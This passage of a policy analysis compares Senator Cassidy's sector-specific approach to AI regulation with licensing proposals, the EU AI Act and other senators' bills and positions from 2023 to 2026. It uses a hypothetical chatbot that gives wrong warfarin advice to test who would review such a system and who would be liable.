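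The change for machinery partly supports Cassidy's view of the EU, since European lawmakers decided that one industry was better off under its own rules, but they kept the rest of the structure. Congress's lack of expertise is a good reason to leave technical decisions to an agency, but it doesn't settle whether that agency should be the FDA or a new body for AI.

### A chatbot that answers medical questions

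Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot that it has never promoted as a medical tool. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot wrongly tells him the combination is safe, and he is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

Under Cassidy's rule, probably no agency would have checked the chatbot's medical answers before its release. The FDA's authority over a device depends on the use its maker intends, and this company intended its chatbot for general use. The FDA could step in if the company began promoting it for treatment advice, and the FTC could act if the company lied about the chatbot's accuracy. The man could sue in state court, but courts have not settled how product liability law applies to a chatbot's answers.

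Cassidy doesn't settle who should be liable either. The Senate HELP Committee white paper lists "the original developer, most recent developer, clinician, or other party" as candidates. It also reports that patient-facing chatbots cut emergency visits at one health system by five percent and saved $1 million. Sector law is better suited to a chatbot like that, because the health system chose it and is responsible for the patients' care.

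Under the 2023 framework, the company would have needed a license, and the oversight body could have audited its testing program before release. Whether the tests would have covered drug interactions depends on rules that nobody has written. After the injury, the company would have to report significant incidents, and the man could sue without facing a Section 230 defense. The senators' 2025 bill would help him much less, because its tests cover dangers such as loss of control, not bad medical advice.

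In the EU, the company would have documented the model and, if the model was large enough, assessed its systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. An assessment of that kind might well miss a mistake about warfarin. No outside body would have had to approve the chatbot. If the company had sold the chatbot as a source of treatment advice, or if a start-up had built a medication adviser on the same model, medical device law would probably have required review by a notified body. The start-up would have been responsible for its own product.

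The man would seek compensation mainly under a separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. He would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused his injury, but not that the company had been careless.

| Design | Check before release | Check after release | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy's rule | None, unless the maker intends a medical use | FDA or the FTC, depending on how the maker promotes it | Unsettled under state law, and Cassidy leaves it open |
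| 2023 framework | Oversight body can audit the developer's testing | Oversight body receives incident reports | AI company, through the oversight body or a private lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | Developer assesses its own model, with a notified body for most medical uses | European Commission for the model, national authorities for medical devices | Manufacturer of a defective product, under separate law |

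None of the three would reliably have caught the error before release. Licensing would have had the best chance, but only if the license depended on tests with the kinds of questions people ask.

### Reviewing a model before release

No sector agency is responsible for reviewing a general-purpose model before its release. This gap is the most serious weakness of sector-specific regulation and the main reason the Future of Life Institute gave Cassidy for adding a central regulator.

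The Institute imagined a virtual medical assistant that favors one company's drug even when another would suit the patient better. The assistant might do this because of its training data, or because its developer profits from the recommendation. A hospital would struggle to notice, because companies that deploy a model often know little about how its developer trained and tested it.

The Institute wanted the central body to test powerful general-purpose systems for bias, reliability, "suitability in different contexts" and catastrophic risk, and to license only those that were "demonstrably safe and ethical." Testing for different contexts could cover the question about warfarin, if the testers thought to include it. The body would also advise sector agencies and coordinate the response to emergencies.

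The Institute also proposed strict liability for these systems, under which a developer would pay for the harm they caused even if the developer had been careful. A hospital that substantially modified a model could share the liability, and doctors would remain responsible for deciding whether to rely on the model.

Early review matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It also matters for harms that belong to no sector, such as the hacking that alarmed Hawley and Blumenthal, which did not come from a hospital or school misusing a product. Federal law already makes hacking a crime, but it generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent does something its operator never asked for. Cassidy's rule would allow Congress to close that gap, but would make it likely that Congress acted only after the damage was done.

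The software industry would do more of the checking where AI is used. SIIA (2023), a trade association with more than 450 member companies, told Cassidy that it favored rules based on use, with the strictest requirements for the riskiest systems. It recommended vetting an off-the-shelf model such as ChatGPT before using it in a classroom, but did not specify who should do this. If the job falls to schools, a large district might manage it, but a small one with a single technology coordinator could not test for much. Thousands of districts would also repeat work that a central body could do once.

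A stronger reply to the Institute is that a central body would lack expertise in each field. It takes a pharmacist to judge an answer about warfarin and a teacher to judge an essay grader. The FDA can evaluate a drug because the maker names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and a trial can measure whether those patients get better. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses, so "demonstrably safe" is much harder to define. Licensing might also entrench the largest companies, as Cassidy warned, unless the threshold for requiring a license is high.

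Legal scholars and computer scientists have raised similar doubts about feasibility. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing. They argued that proposals for regulating AI often fail to match the harms they target and neglect technical and institutional limits, and that reforming laws not specific to AI would sometimes work better. This supports Cassidy's case, though it is a stronger argument against badly designed licenses than against licensing itself. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that a licensing system would first need clear definitions of its key elements, which the 2023 framework mostly lacks.

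Two of the newer bills, the MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead of having the government do all the testing, according to Hashim and colleagues. In the July 2026 version of Trahan's bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee these organizations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). A verifier could hire specialists such as pharmacists, but the under secretary would still need enough expertise to tell a rigorous verifier from a lax one.

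The objection about expertise carries less weight if the central body deals only with dangers that no sector agency covers. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid is its own specialty, and a regulator of schools or hospitals has little reason to develop it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill along these lines in September 2026. It would cover only the most advanced models and require developers to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Existing law would probably still cover a model's wrong answer about warfarin.

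## Cassidy among Republicans on AI

Republican senators have split over whether to create a new AI regulator, whether federal law should displace state AI laws (known as preemption), and whether to put binding duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. In his white paper, Cassidy fairly clearly opposes a new regulator and says little about the other two questions. His position is easiest to understand by comparison with those of Josh Hawley, Ted Cruz of Texas, John Thune of South Dakota and Mitt Romney of Utah.

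| Senator | New regulator | Overriding state AI laws | Duties on developers of advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy | Opposed | No general position, but voted to remove the 2025 moratorium | No proposal |
| Cruz | None proposed | In favor | None in his 2025 plan, but negotiating a bill in 2026 |
| Hawley | In favor in 2023, then testing by the Energy Department in 2025 | Opposed the 2025 moratorium | In favor |
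| Thune | None, with the Commerce Department in charge | In favor, in a 2026 draft | In favor, in a 2026 draft |
| Romney | Left open, then a new office inside the Commerce Department | Not addressed | In favor, through a license |

### Thune's and Romney's narrower plans

Two months after Cassidy's paper, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which sorted AI systems by use. Companies using "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would have had to send the Commerce Department reports on them. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those running critical infrastructure, would have needed risk assessments, and companies would have had to certify their own compliance with the department's standards. The bill passed committee in 2024 but did not advance further.

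Thune accepted Cassidy's premise that AI's risks depend on its use, but Thune's bill would have applied a limited set of common rules to banks, hospitals and employers, which is a mild form of horizontal regulation. Cassidy would first have asked whether lending law or employment law already addressed the risks.

Romney worried about a different harm, that large AI models would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, including Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, proposed a framework that dealt only with this danger. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a license before release, and the type of license would have determined how widely they could share the model. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body should issue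 the licenses. That December Romney introduced a bill that gave the job to a new office in the Commerce Department, but he left the Senate about two weeks later and the bill lapsed.

Romney's licensing plan is closer to Cassidy's than it may appear. It would have left medical software to the FDA and hiring software to employment law, and it covered dangers for which no agency was reviewing models. The two disagree about timing. Cassidy would wait for evidence that existing law had failed, which for the dangers Romney addressed might mean waiting until a pandemic had happened.

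### The 2025 vote on state laws

The argument turned to preemption in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The weaker Senate version would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was its main supporter.

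The proposed moratorium on state AI regulation divided Republicans. Some thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some objected that the measure put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Most Republican governors signed a letter against it, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a softer version, then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, she argued that the moratorium would have stopped states from protecting their citizens against AI's unintended harms.

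The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. Since all 100 senators voted, Cassidy must have voted to remove the moratorium. He doesn't appear to have given a reason.

His vote is weak evidence of what he thinks about preemption. Cruz championed the measure and then also voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. A senator who liked preemption in principle but disliked the ten-year term or the threat to grants would have voted the same way.

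Cassidy's health privacy bill is a better guide to whether he would let states regulate AI, because it would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Gary Hsuanyu Liu. But the bill covers only one field, where federal law has long allowed states to go further. The white paper does not settle the question either, because Congress could assign AI in medicine to the FDA and AI in hiring to the EEOC whether or not it let states add their own rules.

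### Cruz's sandbox

Cruz returned in September 2025 with a broader "light-touch" plan and a bill called the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under supervision while the government relaxes some of its rules. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* describes how the draft bill would work:

1. A company identifies a federal regulation that gets in the way of its AI product and asks for a waiver or modification.
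2. It explains the expected benefit, such as new jobs or better service, lists the foreseeable risks and argues that the benefits outweigh them.
3. The agency that wrote the regulation identifies how consumers would stay protected. If the government approves the request, the waiver lasts for two years at a time.
4. The company reports any incident that causes harm. Customers keep their right to sue for damages.
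5. Each year the director of the White House science office asks Congress to amend or repeal the rules that the program has shown to be unnecessary for safety.

Cruz starts from much the same position as Cassidy. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he told a hearing that day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. Both senators would also change old rules that fit AI badly. But Cruz's bill includes a procedure for finding rules that are too strict and none for finding harms that no rule covers. Cassidy considers both problems in his paper. He thinks device law may be too rigid for software that changes, and he asks whether HIPAA is too narrow.

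J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that companies could get "hall passes from the very rules designed to protect the public." That objection leaves out the conditions in the draft, though customers would be exposed to the product while the government found out whether the rule had mattered. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, applauded the bill.

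Cassidy gives no test for deciding when a framework has failed. A sandbox could partly make up for this, because its supervised waivers would produce evidence about one kind of failure.

Cruz's plan would also "prevent burdensome state AI regulations," but he didn't say at the hearing what federal standard would replace them. Blackburn answered that states had stepped in on copyright because Congress had "proven incapable" of passing protections.

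### "But something is needed"

On October 9, 2025, Cassidy chaired a HELP Committee hearing on what AI could do for patients, workers, children and families. Members of both parties worried about chatbots' effects on minors, according to the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives. Democrats also stressed protecting workers, while Republicans stressed innovation. Bernie Sanders, who leads the committee's Democrats, had just released a report that claimed AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. That estimate came from a model based on ChatGPT, which is weak evidence for such a large number.

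The Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI’s Impact on American Families* gives the prepared text of Cassidy's opening speech. He praised AI's uses in clinical trials and classrooms, then turned to the testimony of Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after what she described as months of manipulation and sexual grooming by chatbots. Cassidy called this "heartbreaking and unacceptable." He and Hawley had written to AI developers that October calling for stronger safeguards for children. Garcia had campaigned against the moratorium on state laws.

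Cassidy then asked for protection of privacy, families and children, and for safeguards "between AI and workers." He added, "A one-size-fits-all approach will not work. But something is needed."

The first of those sentences repeats the white paper almost word for word. Most of what Cassidy did next fits the last step of his 2023 rule, even though the second sentence sounds like a change. Within weeks he introduced his education and health privacy bills, which build on FERPA and HIPAA. For workers, he recommended training and predicted disruption that "does not have to be a bad disruption," but he proposed no law on the workplace surveillance he had identified as a gap two years earlier.

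Cassidy's rule is harder to apply to children's chatbots, because no sector agency is clearly responsible for a chatbot that a teenager talks to at home. He and Hawley took their complaint directly to the developers in a nonbinding letter. Cassidy could support a law on companion chatbots without giving up his premise, since it could still be a rule about one use of AI. Later that month, Hawley proposed binding rules in the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and make them check users' ages.

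Cassidy's position changed mainly in who bore the burden of proof. In 2023 he warned at least as much about hasty new law as about AI, and left it to others to show that existing law was failing. By October 2025 he took it as given that Congress had to act, but he still did not ask for a general AI regulator or for duties on developers of advanced models.

### The White House framework of March 2026

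On March 20, 2026, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a four-page set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress. Like Cassidy, the administration favored relying on existing agencies and opposed a separate federal body for AI. In health care, this suggests continued reliance on the FDA and the agencies that oversee Medicare and health records, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). The administration also endorsed sandboxes, as Cruz had.

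The White House proposal went well beyond Cassidy on state law. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*), and they could not penalize a developer when someone else used its product to break the law. They could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and decide where to allow data centers. The limit on liability is slightly at odds with Cassidy's paper, which leaves developers' liability open.

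The white paper's largest omission is catastrophic risks, such as AI agents escaping control. Kim and O'Brien report that the framework does not address these risks either, though it recommends that national security agencies learn to understand the most advanced systems.

None of this shows that Cassidy influenced the administration. Thierer and others had been arguing for relying on existing agencies since at least 2023, and that approach suited an administration that disliked new regulation anyway.

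Two days before the White House acted, Blackburn released a 291-page draft that would restrict state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and set up a formal program to evaluate advanced systems. She had helped defeat a moratorium that offered states no federal protections in return, and her draft suggests that she objected more to the lack of protections than to preemption itself.

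### Controls on releasing models

The administration was soon controlling some advanced models without waiting for Congress. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, supported the order but urged agencies to consider, in any voluntary testing, that AI might become able to improve itself without human help.

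On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats these interventions as licensing in practice.

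Cassidy's paper does not separate the idea that existing agencies should govern AI with the powers they have from the idea that the law should regulate AI where people use it. These controls fit only the first idea. The Commerce Department used its existing powers, but it regulated the models themselves, regardless of how a hospital or a school might have used them. So a government can follow Cassidy's advice about agencies and still end up with something like the licensing he argued against. The result may even be worse than licensing, because export law is meant to control who receives a technology and gives developers no standard for showing that a model is safe.

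Hawley welcomed the administration's informal checks but wanted Congress to "put a little more process around it," as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports.

### The stalled Senate bill

By September 2026 the dispute among Republicans was mostly about advanced models. Trump called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He softened somewhat in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

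Thune, by then majority leader, politely disagreed with the president. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he said of the most advanced models, while still urging a light touch, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). His new bill with Klobuchar builds on their 2023 bill but targets catastrophic risks from advanced models instead of particular uses of AI. Negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan reports.

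Cruz proposed waivers from federal rules and a year later was negotiating new duties for developers, a bigger change in position than any Cassidy has made.

Other Republicans wanted less regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana thought AI companies could "self-police." Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress might then turn into law. John Kennedy, Louisiana's other senator, tried to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought it the only feasible measure in the near term. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill the same day, September 16.

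Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged later that month that their talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Preemption of state laws was one obstacle to wider support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes it if the federal standard is too weak.

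Cassidy appears to have said nothing in public about advanced models since June 2026. That may be partly because the Commerce Committee handles AI in general and his committee does not. Under his rule, he could support Thune's bill if he accepted that no existing agency has the power to deal with catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether he would also accept the bill's limits on state law.
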